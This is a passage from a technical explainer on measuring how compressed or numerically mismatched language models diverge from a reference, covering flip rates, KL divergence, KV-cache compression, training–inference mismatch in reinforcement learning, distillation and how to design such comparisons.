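| High percentile of loss or KL divergence | How bad the worst positions are | A failing group smaller than the share above the percentile; whether those positions affect the answer |
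| Maximum | The single worst position | How many others are nearly as bad |
| Mean KL divergence | Which copy of one model moved further on one text | The number of flips, when models or texts differ |
| Mean total variation | Roughly how many top tokens changed | Which ones changed, and whether they came in clusters |
| Top-token agreement | Exactly how many top tokens changed | How far the probabilities moved; whether the changes did harm |
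| Flip rate by top-two gap or entropy | Whether flips occur at near-ties or against a clear favourite | Whether the changed tokens alter the answer |
| LongPPL | How well a model uses distant text | Failures that don't depend on distant text |

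## What does scoring on fixed text miss about free generation?

Most of the summaries in the table above come from scoring both models on fixed text. This keeps the comparison fair but undoes every flip immediately. If the changed model prefers a wrong digit, the evaluator still supplies the right one before the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

In free generation, a mistake stays in the text, but the two models' outputs are hard to compare. Suppose the reference model writes 100 tokens, and the changed model writes the same text with one extra word, "final", at position 41.

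| Position | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | the | total | is | 12 | apples |
| Changed model, fixed text | the | final | is | 12 | apples |
| Changed model, free generation | the | final | total | is | 12 |

On fixed text, the evaluator replaces "final" with "total" before moving on, and the other 99 predictions match, so the disagreement is 1%. In free generation, the extra word pushes every later word one place to the right. Positions 41 to 100 all differ (assuming no word happens to line up with a copy of itself), so the disagreement is 60%, although both texts mean the same thing.

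Now suppose another changed model writes "13" instead of "12" at position 43 and copies the wrong number twice later on.

| Measure | Extra "final" | "13" for "12" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on fixed text | 1% | 1% |
| Position-by-position disagreement in free generation | 60% | 3% |
| Matching tokens before the first split | 40 | 42 |
| Identical response | No | No |
| Same final answer | Yes | No |

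Scoring on fixed text gives 1% in both cases because the evaluator supplies the correct "12" each time the number comes up again. Position-by-position disagreement in free generation makes the harmless change look twenty times as bad as the harmful one. The last three measures don't depend on the texts staying aligned, but only one of them, agreement on the final answer, distinguishes the two cases.

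### Finding the first split

*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) introduced measuring where two texts first split. The original model writes a continuation greedily, and the compressed model scores it in a single pass. The "first divergent token" is the number of tokens before the compressed model's top choice first differs from the text. The "share of divergent tokens" counts every position where they differ, so dividing it by the text's length gives the flip rate.

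A single pass is enough because both models have the same preceding tokens until the first flip. The first flip on the original's greedy text is therefore where the two models' outputs would diverge in free generation, apart from rounding noise. If there is no flip, the two responses would be identical. An evaluator can get the first two measures without generating any text with the compressed model, but only if the fixed text is the original model's own greedy output rather than, for example, a Wikipedia article.

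Deiseroth and colleagues also proved that two models can have almost equal perplexity even when their greedy choices differ at every position. Suppose each position has two possible tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and the other reverses them. On a text that repeats the first token, the perplexities are 1.996 and 2.004, yet the models' greedy choices never match.

Perplexity limits the flip rate if the text is the original model's own greedy output. A token that the compressed model doesn't rank first has a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the compressed model's mean loss divided by 0.693. A mean loss of 0.07 nats, for example, allows at most about 10% flips. A high loss doesn't imply flips, though, because a model can be unsure everywhere and still rank the same tokens first.

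In a test on Llama 2, the first divergent token distinguished removing the smallest weights from removing random ones, while perplexity did no better than guessing. Deiseroth and colleagues then used the first divergent token to decide how heavily to prune each of a model's 280 components. They removed over 90% of the weights in 40 components, and removed 15 of those 40 completely.

The first split is less useful for long responses, where almost every pair of texts splits somewhere. If each token has an independent 1% chance of flipping, 37% of 100-token responses stay identical, but only 0.7% of 500-token ones do. The comparison between number formats had this problem with one reasoning model, whose 100 responses all split. The position of the split also doesn't show what follows it, and a model can recover from a bad token. Under sampling, even two runs of the same model will split, so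 the evaluator needs to compare success rates over many runs.

### When compressed memory writes code

Much of the recent evidence on this problem comes from compressing the key-value (KV) cache, which holds two intermediate results, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. The cache grows with the text, so engineers shrink it by dropping entries or storing them with fewer bits. An error in one entry can then affect every later token for which the model uses that entry.

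*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compressed the cache of Qwen3-Coder-30B to a quarter of its size with KVzip, which drops the entries it scores as least important. F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping text, stayed above 75% of its uncompressed value on both a coding task and a tool-calling task. But the share of coding responses that were valid patches, in the standard format for changing a program, fell to nearly zero, and the share of tool-calling responses with every function name and argument correct fell below 10%.

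Part of this contrast comes from how strict the tests are. Like the earlier response with 20 hard positions, a 20-token function call is entirely right only 36% of the time with a 5% error rate per token, and 0.3% of the time with a 25% error rate. An F1 loss of up to a quarter is also a sign of problems. Still, the strict tests are closer to what users need, since losing a few characters can turn a command to delete log files into a command to delete everything.

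The damage varied by task. With Llama-70B, even the mildest KVzip setting cut function-call accuracy to about 31% of its uncompressed level. On two long-generation tasks with Qwen-32B, dropping entries lowered scores by about 10 percentage points when it ran at the same speed as the exact method described below.

Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to small divergences that add up. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses exactly equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over responses sampled from the reference model. With KVzip, the divergence was about 0.023 nats per token, which added up to about 6 nats over 250 tokens. The compressed model therefore gives a typical response from the original model about 1/400 of the probability that the original model gave it.

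This ratio compares two probabilities, both of which may be tiny because there are so many ways to write the same program. Yao and colleagues instead treat it as the chance that the compressed model reproduces the original's output, which is incorrect. A large total also doesn't prove harm, because using synonyms at different rates adds to it.

A small total KL can rule out harm. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of any outcome, such as passing a test, can differ between the models by at most √(total KL / 2). A total of 0.02 nats limits the difference to 10 percentage points. The total is the per-token average times the length, so at 0.023 nats per token it reaches 2 nats after 87 tokens, where the limit is 100 points and no longer rules anything out. An average that looks negligible for one token therefore gives no guarantee for a 250-token program.

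VeriCache avoids the damage with a form of speculative decoding in which the same model drafts and checks the tokens. It drafts up to a few dozen tokens with the compressed cache, then checks them all in one pass with the full cache and corrects the first mismatch. Under greedy decoding, the output is the same as with the full cache, apart from hardware noise, and generation is up to four times as fast.

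The number of draft tokens it keeps is a version of the first-split measure. With the cache at a quarter of its size and drafts of 30 tokens, Qwen-32B kept about 19 tokens per draft and Llama-70B about 23. If mismatches were independent and equally likely at every token, these figures would imply flip rates of roughly 3% and 2%. At those rates, fewer than 1 in 100 responses of 250 tokens would match the original throughout.

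### Letting errors build up on fixed text

A common way to test a compressed cache is to process a long text in one pass and compress the resulting keys and values in parallel. This misses how errors build on one another during generation, when the model computes each new key and value from a cache that is already slightly wrong, then compresses them too. The errors build up even if the model never chooses a wrong token.

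In *KVarN*, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with a test called "pseudo-decode". They divide a fixed text into blocks and compress the cache after each one, so the model processes later blocks using the compressed cache. In Qwen3-4B, errors in the attention output grew as the text got longer and were larger than in the usual test. Pseudo-decode takes little compute and keeps the two models aligned, but it reproduces only part of free generation, because the cached values drift as they would in use while the evaluator still supplies every token.

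The same paper found that replacing the worst 5% of cache errors with precise values improved the KL divergence of the model's output more than fixing the other 95%, even though the other 95% contained more of the total squared error. An engineer minimising the average squared error would therefore focus on the 95%, where fixes help less.

Muller and colleagues split the squared error in a key into two parts,

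(‖K‖ − ‖K′‖)² + 2‖K‖‖K′‖(1 − cos θ),

where K is the original key, K′ is the compressed one and θ is the angle between them. The first part is an error in length and the second an error in direction. If a key of length 10 becomes a key of length 12 pointing the same way, the error is 4, all of it from length. The largest errors were mostly of this kind. A token's attention score for a key is proportional to the key's length, so a key that is 20% too long has a score 20% too far from zero.

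KVarN reduces these errors by rotating the keys and values to spread out extreme numbers, then rescaling them by token as well as by channel. The table compares it with KIVI, an earlier method, in free generation. Both use about 2.3 bits per number, and each figure is the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Uncompressed | KIVI | KVarN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 61.1% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
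| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 82.6% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Phi-4-14B, MATH500 | 84.9% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Phi-4-14B, HumanEval | 88.9% | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The AIME difference is uncertain because KIVI's score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs. The Phi-4 results are much clearer and fit the claim that preventing large, accumulating errors protects the final answer, but they don't show how well the pseudo-decode error would predict accuracy for other methods.

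Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. In *KVSCULPT*, Jiang and Jin (2026) replace the older part of the cache with a smaller set of artificial keys and values, which they optimise separately at each layer to reproduce that layer's attention output. They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on passages from books, using 2,048 tokens of context and scoring the model on the next 128 tokens of the fixed text. In the three layers they checked, the error was within 8% of the best result from 100 random starts, but the model's final predictions still diverged from the original's.

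Jiang and Jin attribute the remaining divergence to errors that compound across layers. That is plausible, but the smaller cache may also have too few entries for even a nearly optimal fit to be good, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. It does show that improving the fit at each layer has a limit. A weaker optimiser made the layer errors 17 to 95 times larger and the output divergence 8 to 15 times larger on the easier passages, so the two aren't proportional.

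The averages hide a lot of variation here as well. With the cache at 30% of its original size, the mean KL divergence over five passages was 0.0575 nats, but no passage was close to that value. Three were below 0.01 nats, and the other two, at 0.117 and 0.143, accounted for 90% of the total.

### Scoring the changed model's own text

Scoring on fixed text can't show whether a changed model writes longer responses, since the evaluator decides where the text ends. Longer responses can be one of the largest effects of compression. In *KVarN*'s tests, Phi-4-14B compressed with KIVI wrote an average of 4,929 tokens per HumanEval problem, compared with 3,015 without compression.

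In a more extreme case, reported in *RATIO*, Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits with AWQ, a method that protects the weights most important to the model's output. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 60.1% to 30.9%, and average response length rose from about 10,000 tokens to 38,000. On grade-school mathematics, responses became almost eight times as long.

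Bao and colleagues used both fixed and freely generated text to find the words responsible. They first ran the original and compressed models on the same written solutions and looked for tokens that compression had made more likely. They note that such shifts alone don't show inefficient reasoning, so they then had the compressed model write its own solutions and the original model score them position by position. They also checked whether the suspect tokens were associated with wrong answers and repetition.

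Scoring the compressed model's own text makes the two models comparable at each position again, because both have the same preceding tokens. But those tokens now include the compressed model's mistakes, so the comparison covers contexts that the original model might never produce. VeriCache's checking step works the same way, except that it stops at the first mismatch.

Bao and colleagues selected 21 tokens for this model and lowered the logit of each by a different amount. Accuracy rose from 30.9% to 40.7%, and average length halved to 18,500 tokens. This recovered a third of the lost accuracy, so writing certain words too often was only part of the problem.

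### Did two compressions really change 40% of tokens?

The difference between fixed text and free generation also matters for a claim in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. In this book, Verma (2026) suggests that token disagreement may level off near 40% whatever the cause, based on two compression methods that disturb different parts of a model. Compressing the cache of Qwen3-14B to 8 bits made about 40% of tokens disagree with the original, and compressing the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits with AWQ made 42.8% disagree (137 of 320).

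These figures are alarming if they are flip rates on shared text, but if the two models wrote their own responses, a few flips followed by misaligned text could produce the same figures. Suppose 3% of tokens flip, responses are 64 tokens long, and three-quarters of positions differ once two texts have split. The texts match for an average of 28 tokens, leaving 36, so the overall disagreement is ¾ × 36/64, or about 42%.

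Verma defines the book's test as running both versions on the same preceding tokens and says that the 8-bit cache result used this method. The book's sample code also scores one set of tokens with both versions. In another chapter, Verma warns that a model can predict the next token well from correct text and still fail to write a correct answer by itself.

However, the numbers are hard to reconcile with that description. The mean KL divergence for AWQ was 6.86 nats. If the tokens that agreed contributed little, the 137 that disagreed must have averaged about 16 nats. A token would have that divergence if the original model were certain of it and the compressed model gave it a probability of one in nine million. Two texts that have drifted apart can easily produce such values, because each model is confidently predicting the next word of a different sentence. On shared text, such values would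 suggest a badly broken model or a calculation error. In Felicio's tests, simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median of 0.11 nats, and divergences as large as Verma's appeared only at 2 bits, where nearly every top token changed.

The 40% figure for the 8-bit cache is also surprising compared with the results in *VeriCache*. At a 40% flip rate, a draft would average only 1.5 correct tokens before the first mismatch. Yao and colleagues' models produced about 20 before a mismatch, even with three-quarters of the cache missing.

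Other details suggest that the book mixes results from different tests. Verma repeatedly describes the 40% comparison as having a "matched seed" at temperature zero, but a random seed has no role in scoring fixed text. The definition calls for 100 to 500 prompts, which would leave fewer than four tokens per prompt in a sample of 320. Verma also calls another compression method, with a divergence of 0.0055 nats, about 50 times cleaner than AWQ, but 6.86 is about 1,250 times 0.0055. A ratio of 50 fits the 0.286 nats the book gives for AWQ on a different model.

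Only the original records could show whether the texts had diverged. Until someone checks those records, 40% isn't safe to use as a flip rate. If the texts did diverge, the figure depends mainly on how early they diverged and how long the responses were, so two compressions could both be near 40% just because their responses had similar lengths.

The proposed levelling-off has problems even if the comparison used shared text. Verma reasons that top-two gaps in mathematics and code are typically 1 to 3 logits, so any disturbance of that size will flip about half of the contested tokens. But the median gap in the mathematics answers from the batching experiments was 6.25, and Felicio's 2-bit results show no sign of a ceiling at 40%. Verma calls the idea a hypothesis and sensibly proposes testing it by comparing the distribution of gaps with the distribution of logit movements. That test also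 needs shared text, because once the responses diverge, the difference between two logits no longer measures the effect of compression.

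## Can averages miss a failure that is building up during training?

Reinforcement learning usually involves two copies of a model that differ slightly, even when nobody intends them to. The model writes several responses to a problem, a grader scores them, and an update makes the tokens in the better responses more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Developers usually split this work between two programs. A generating program built for speed, such as vLLM, writes the responses. A training program then recalculates the probability of every token and computes the update. Both use the same weights, but they add and round numbers differently (much as batching did in the earlier experiments), so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

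The mismatch at one token is

δ = ln p_train − ln p_gen.

The exponential of δ is the ratio p_train/p_gen, which can be used to correct the update. Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.45. Then δ is −0.105 and the ratio is 0.90. In 1,000 attempts, the generating program would write the token about 500 times and the training program about 450 times. Multiplying the token's weight in the update by 0.90 corrects for the difference.

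### One bad token in a long response

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan on a model for text, images and sound, describes how training can collapse under this mismatch. During reinforcement learning on questions about images, entropy and mismatch rose together, and garbled tokens appeared in the responses. A severe mismatch at a few tokens, or even one, often triggered the collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and about 0.01 in the training program, while the difference over the rest of the response averaged about 0.001.

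Meituan explains the failure as a feedback loop. Rounding lets the model pick a token that should almost never appear, and the rest of the output continues from that mistake. If training then raises the token's probability, the model picks it more often.

Such a token barely changes an average over the response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one difference of 0.39 raises the mean difference from 0.001 to 0.0014. The geometric mean of the ratios barely changes either. The bad token's ratio is 0.01/0.40 = 0.025, which has a logarithm of −3.69. If the other 999 ratios are 1, the geometric mean of all 1,000 is e^(−3.69/1000) = 0.996, so a filter on that mean would let the response through.

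Multiplying the ratios without averaging would keep the 0.025, but it would also accumulate ordinary noise. If δ varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a value of −3.69, the logarithm of 0.025, would hardly stand out.

Meituan therefore set a fixed limit on how much the two probabilities can differ at any token. If one token exceeds the limit, the developers discard the whole response, because the later tokens depend on that token. A second filter discards responses with unusually high entropy for their batch. Two existing corrections based on the ratio had delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps, whereas rewards rose steadily with the filters.

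This doesn't prove that single tokens caused the collapse, because the number of responses containing a difference above 0.4 rose along with entropy and update size, and any of the three could have driven the others. Meituan also used the two filters together, so we can't tell how much the per-token limit contributed. The limit also discards a larger share of longer responses, because they have more chances to exceed it. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit, the filter would discard about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

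### Training with the mismatch removed

To show that mismatch causes a collapse, we need a run without mismatch that is otherwise the same. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides such a run using VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the training program and adds numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, which makes it somewhat slower.

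With vLLM, the mismatch is easy to overlook. In one response, Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". vLLM and the training program agreed closely at most of these tokens, but at "that", the training program's first choice was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 0.56. During training of a smaller Qwen model, the average size of δ in each batch was small, but the largest values were near 1, which means the two programs' probabilities for the same token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

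The first experiment used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update from each batch of responses. It lacks the usual safeguards that might hide the mismatch's effect. The table shows the rewards for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

| Generating program | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
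| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. Since the runs differed only in the generating program, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training. In these runs, the loss and the size of the updates became abnormal too, so an engineer would have had some warning.

The warning was weaker with GRPO, a popular method that makes several updates from each batch. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability before those updates, which helps limit how much the model changes. The old probability can come from either program, and the researchers tried both with the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

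With VeXact, where the two choices are identical, the training reward stayed around 0.93. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds. With vLLM and old probabilities from the training program, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It then partly recovered, fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665. With old probabilities from vLLM, the reward fell to roughly 0.4 but didn't collapse to zero.

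Engineers often watch an average KL estimate to see how far a model has moved. In the run that eventually collapsed, two such estimates stayed close to the control's for the first 700 steps, by which time the reward had already more than halved. If *r* is the current probability divided by the old one, the estimates average

K1 = −ln r and K3 = (r − 1) − ln r.

K1 can be positive or negative, so its terms can cancel when averaged. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, their K1 values are −0.69 and 0.69, and the mean is zero. K3, which is never negative, gives 0.31 and 0.19 for the same tokens, with a mean of 0.25.

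The researchers use this cancellation to explain why K1 was even lower than in the control, but it can't explain why K3 stayed flat. The more basic problem is probably that the training program computed both probabilities in *r*. Because the formula doesn't include the generating program's probabilities, even a list of *r* at every token wouldn't have shown the mismatch directly. K1 and K3 both rose noticeably in the run that took old probabilities from vLLM.

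The researchers found a skew that the KL estimates missed when they separated tokens in responses that scored better than others to the same problem from tokens in responses that scored worse. They calculated each token's contribution to the loss, −(r − 1)A, where A is positive for the better responses and negative for the worse ones. With vLLM's old probabilities, the contributions stayed near zero. With the training program's old probabilities, as in the run that collapsed, they shifted more in the worse responses than in the better ones. This systematically skewed the updates, and the skew could build up even if no single token looked extreme.

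Another test suggests that the harm was widespread. Over the first ten steps of training on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their scores should have produced, compared with none when using VeXact. A share of 17.3% is far too large to be rare outliers, so the study shows that mismatch can cause a collapse, but not that a few bad tokens are the whole cause.

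The correction that came closest to the control dealt with both kinds of error by capping the ratio at individual tokens and rejecting responses whose total mismatch was too large. The total can be a sum of K3 values, which doesn't dilute a bad token as an average would. The token with a ratio of 0.025 would add 2.71 to the sum, while 999 tokens with a δ of 0.01 each would together add only 0.05.

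Mismatch may also be partly a symptom of problems in the model. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) finds that growing mismatch often comes with abnormal entropy, either very low or rising sharply, and interprets this as a sign that the model itself is going wrong. In the VeXact control, removing mismatch prevents some collapses, but a failing model could still make the mismatch worse.

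### Which tokens carry the mismatch?

The same numerical error has a larger effect on the ratio when a token is unlikely. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio as

p_train/p_gen = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where *p* is the training program's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. If ε is 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 2.55 for one with a probability of 0.10.

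In about 12 million tokens from an ordinary Qwen model, which uses all its weights for every token, ε was larger than 1 in size at 0.028% of tokens and never exceeded 2.13. In about 12 million tokens from a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, it was larger than 1 at 1.13% of tokens and reached 19.4. The mixture-of-experts model likely had larger values because tiny errors can send a token through different subnetworks. The two programs chose different subnetworks in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers.

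The bad token in *LongCat-Next* has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 and an ε of −4.2, about twice the magnitude of the largest ε in the ordinary model. Ordinary rounding alone is therefore unlikely to produce such a token in a model of that kind.

A fixed cap on the ratio mainly affects unlikely tokens, because their ratios vary most. Yu and colleagues instead tighten the cap as a token's probability rises, so that it allows about the same ε at every probability. The mixture-of-experts model trained this way averaged 34.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.4% with a fixed cap and 31.0% with no correction. The fixed-cap result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

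Unlikely tokens also have more influence on each update. An update pushes the chosen token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 99 times as strong at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.99. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hampers learning from likely tokens. Rounding errors in unlikely tokens' probabilities can also add up because they tend to have the same sign. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the generating program being more likely to write a token when rounding has raised its probability.

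The size of an update also depends on the position. In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a token's update tends to be larger when both its probability and the entropy are low, which happens when the model is confident at a position but sampling picks an unlikely token. They report that about 0.01% of tokens can cause instability, or about one in a 10,000-token response.

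A filter that selects only uncertain positions would miss these tokens. Suppose the generating program gives one token a probability of 0.998 and another 0.002, and sampling picks the second. The entropy is only 0.014 nats. If the training program gives that token a probability of 0.001, the ratio is 0.5, although the two probabilities differ by only 0.001.

A limit on the ratio and a limit on the absolute difference can therefore lead to opposite decisions. The first two rows below are examples from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They describe a change in the model during training, but the arithmetic is the same for mismatch.

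| First probability | Second probability | Ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.39 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A common rule allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. It would accept the change in the first row, which moves a lot of probability, and restrict the change in the second, which moves very little. Qi and colleagues consider this backwards and propose limiting the absolute change or a divergence instead. Such a limit would catch the token from *LongCat-Next* in the third row, but not the one in the last row, where the ratio is far from 1 at a confident position.

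Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, set a limit that depends on entropy. In their training runs, the generating program also used weights that were several updates old. The size of δ generally grew with entropy, roughly in proportion to its square root, except for unlikely tokens sampled at confident positions, where it could be far larger. They therefore keep a token only if

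δ² / (H + c) ≤ τ,

where *H* is the entropy in the generating program, *c* is a small constant and τ is the limit. For the token in the last row of the table, δ² is 0.48. Ignoring *c*, its score is about 33 at an entropy of 0.014 nats, but the same δ would score only 0.4 at an entropy of 1.21 nats, as in the four-word example.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering hard questions by searching documents, a model trained with this rule scored 37.3%. The best competing rule scored 34.9%, and training without a rule of this kind scored 28.9%. On AIME 2025, though, one competing rule had a slightly higher average score. Because most of these runs combined old weights with numerical mismatch, the gains don't show how much the rule helps against mismatch alone.

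Harmful unlikely tokens also occur at uncertain positions. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes gibberish that began where entropy spiked. The top three tokens there had a median combined probability of 0.7. The rest was spread over many unlikely tokens, and sampling picked one of them. The report recommends excluding extremely unlikely tokens during generation and telling the training program which ones were excluded, so that the generation and training programs rescale the remaining probabilities in the same way. Excluding too many could hurt, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) notes that rare tokens also help a model keep exploring different lines of reasoning.

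### When teacher and student agree on a wrong answer

Average agreement can also mislead when one model learns from another. In on-policy distillation, the kind of training tested in *TIP*, a student model writes a response and learns from a stronger teacher's probabilities for the same tokens. Whether the two models agree on a token is not a reliable sign of whether that token is a mistake.

Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, tested this idea on 1,024 responses to mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Ma calculated K3 at each token, with *r* as the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and counted values up to 0.15 as low divergence. The teacher's probability can therefore range from about 55% to 165% of the student's, so "near agreement" is a fairly loose description. The table gives each group's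 share of all response tokens.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low divergence | 24.6% | 67.8% |
| High divergence | 1.6% | 6.0% |

Two-thirds of all tokens were low-divergence tokens in wrong responses. In further runs with cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.25, this share never fell below 68%. In 89% to 100% of wrong responses, more than 80% of the tokens were low-divergence, so the pattern didn't come from a few long responses.

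The 67.8% is less striking than it looks, because 64% of the responses were wrong and wrong responses were 1.6 times as long as right ones. A better comparison is the share of low-divergence tokens within each column, which is 94% for right answers and 92% for wrong ones. Average agreement therefore barely distinguishes right responses from wrong ones.

Average agreement between the student and teacher models can stay high even when the student makes a mistake early on. Suppose the student writes 13 instead of 12, then correctly adds 5 to get 18. The teacher's input includes the 13, so it also gives 18 a high probability, and the two models agree on nearly every token after the mistake.

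The teacher's inability to solve the questions doesn't fully explain the problem. Ma repeated the test on problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student was now right 87% of the time, but low-divergence tokens still made up 93% of its wrong responses, compared with 94% of its right ones.

Ma then trained the student in three ways, with two runs each. Final accuracy averaged 76.2% with training on all responses, 75.2% with right responses only, and 77.0% with right responses and an extra term that favoured them over wrong responses to the same problem. None of the methods consistently reduced the share of low-divergence tokens in wrong responses. Two runs per method are too few to establish which is best.

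The training signal doesn't show where a response went wrong. A rule that uses only a token's divergence and whether the final answer was right must treat a sound step before the mistake the same as a pointless step after it when their divergences match. Ma suggests having the teacher continue from different points in the student's response. As in the search for cliff tokens, a sharp drop in the success rate would show roughly where the mistake is, even if the two models agreed at every token nearby.

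## How should a comparison be designed and reported so that such failures show?

A comparison can miss a failure concentrated at a few positions even when the evaluator has recorded every position in every response. This can happen because of how the evaluator groups or weights the positions, or because the evaluator skips a control or tests too few positions.

### Sort by the reference model's gap

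Both models have a top-two gap at every position, so the evaluator has to choose which gap to sort by. The reference model's gap measures the lead that the change had to overturn. The changed model's gap already includes the effect of the change, so sorting by it can put a flip in the wrong group.

Suppose a test has 1,000 positions, and the evaluator calls a position fragile if its gap is below 1. The reference model has a gap of 0.5 at 100 positions and 4 at the other 900. A fault in the changed copy lowers the gap by 4.5 at 20 of the confident positions, so another token now leads by 0.5 there, and the other 980 positions are unchanged.

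| Gap used for sorting | Flips at "fragile" positions | Flips at "confident" positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's | 0 of 100 (0%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| Changed model's | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 0 of 880 (0%) |

Sorting flips by the changed model's gap makes a serious fault look like harmless noise at near-ties. It can also put a near-tie flipped by random noise in the confident group. For example, if the reference gap is 0.1 and noise moves it by 1.5 in the rival's favour, the rival ends up 1.4 ahead, so the flip is counted as confident.

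A live system that has to decide which tokens to recompute should still sort them by the changed model's gap, because it has no other gap to use. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), Khan, L and Misri tested a small Qwen model that normally uses 4 bits of each weight and repeats a step with 8 bits when it looks uncertain. On 36,724 positions, repeating the roughly 15% with the smallest 4-bit gaps would have caught 94% of the flips. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), Shewale, Kumar and Yadav compressed reward models, which score other models' responses. They used the original model's gap between two responses' scores to explain which preferences changed, and used the compressed model's gap only to choose which comparisons to repeat at full precision.

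The confident group belongs in the report even though it usually has almost no flips. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested software that converts models to run on users' devices. A small gap predicted the flips well when conversion preserved accuracy, but not when it broke the model.

A similar bias arises when the evaluator uses the same random samples to estimate the quantity used for sorting and to measure the change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words before test questions and measured how much each question's success rate changed. They also measured how uncertain the model was without the extra words. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66 when both came from the same attempts, but 0.21 when they came from separate ones. If a few baseline attempts fail by chance, the question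 looks uncertain, and its success rate also seems to change when later attempts don't repeat those failures. Anyone who sorts positions by an estimated success probability should therefore sort with half of the samples and measure the change with the other half.

### Fix the cutoffs beforehand

The flip rate at fragile positions depends heavily on the gap cutoff used to define them. In the Wikipedia batching experiment, all 62 flips had gaps below 0.05, so raising the cutoff above that adds positions but no flips, which lowers the rate.

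| Fragile if the gap is below | Positions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,405 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 2,563 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 10,384 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 17,104 | 0.36% |

All four rates are correct, but an evaluator who chose the cutoff after seeing them could make the same noise look 12 times better or worse. It's safer to set several cutoffs on separate data and report them all. Khan and colleagues used 32 training problems to find the cutoffs that would select 3%, 7%, 15% and 30% of positions. These were gaps of 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2.88, and on the test problems they selected 2.6%, 6.1%, 14.7% and 29.3%.

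When two changed copies share a reference model, they should also share its groups. Recalculating a percentile for each copy would compare different positions.

Using more groups can inflate the measured error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated a model whose confidence matched its accuracy perfectly, then sorted its predictions into 15 groups by confidence. The standard measure of calibration error was still large. This measure adds up the differences between confidence and accuracy in each group regardless of direction, so chance differences can't cancel.

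### Does each token or each response count equally?

Suppose an evaluator scores two compressed copies on the same 100 responses. Ninety of the responses have 100 tokens and ten have 5,000.

| Flip rate | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 1% | 3% |
| Long responses | 3% | 2% |
| All, with each token counting equally | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| All, with each response counting equally | 1.2% | 2.9% |

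Copy B is better per token, but copy A is better per response. The ranking reverses because the ten long responses contain 85% of the tokens. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the same choice for text categories, where counting every text equally represents the sample better but can let large categories dominate the result.

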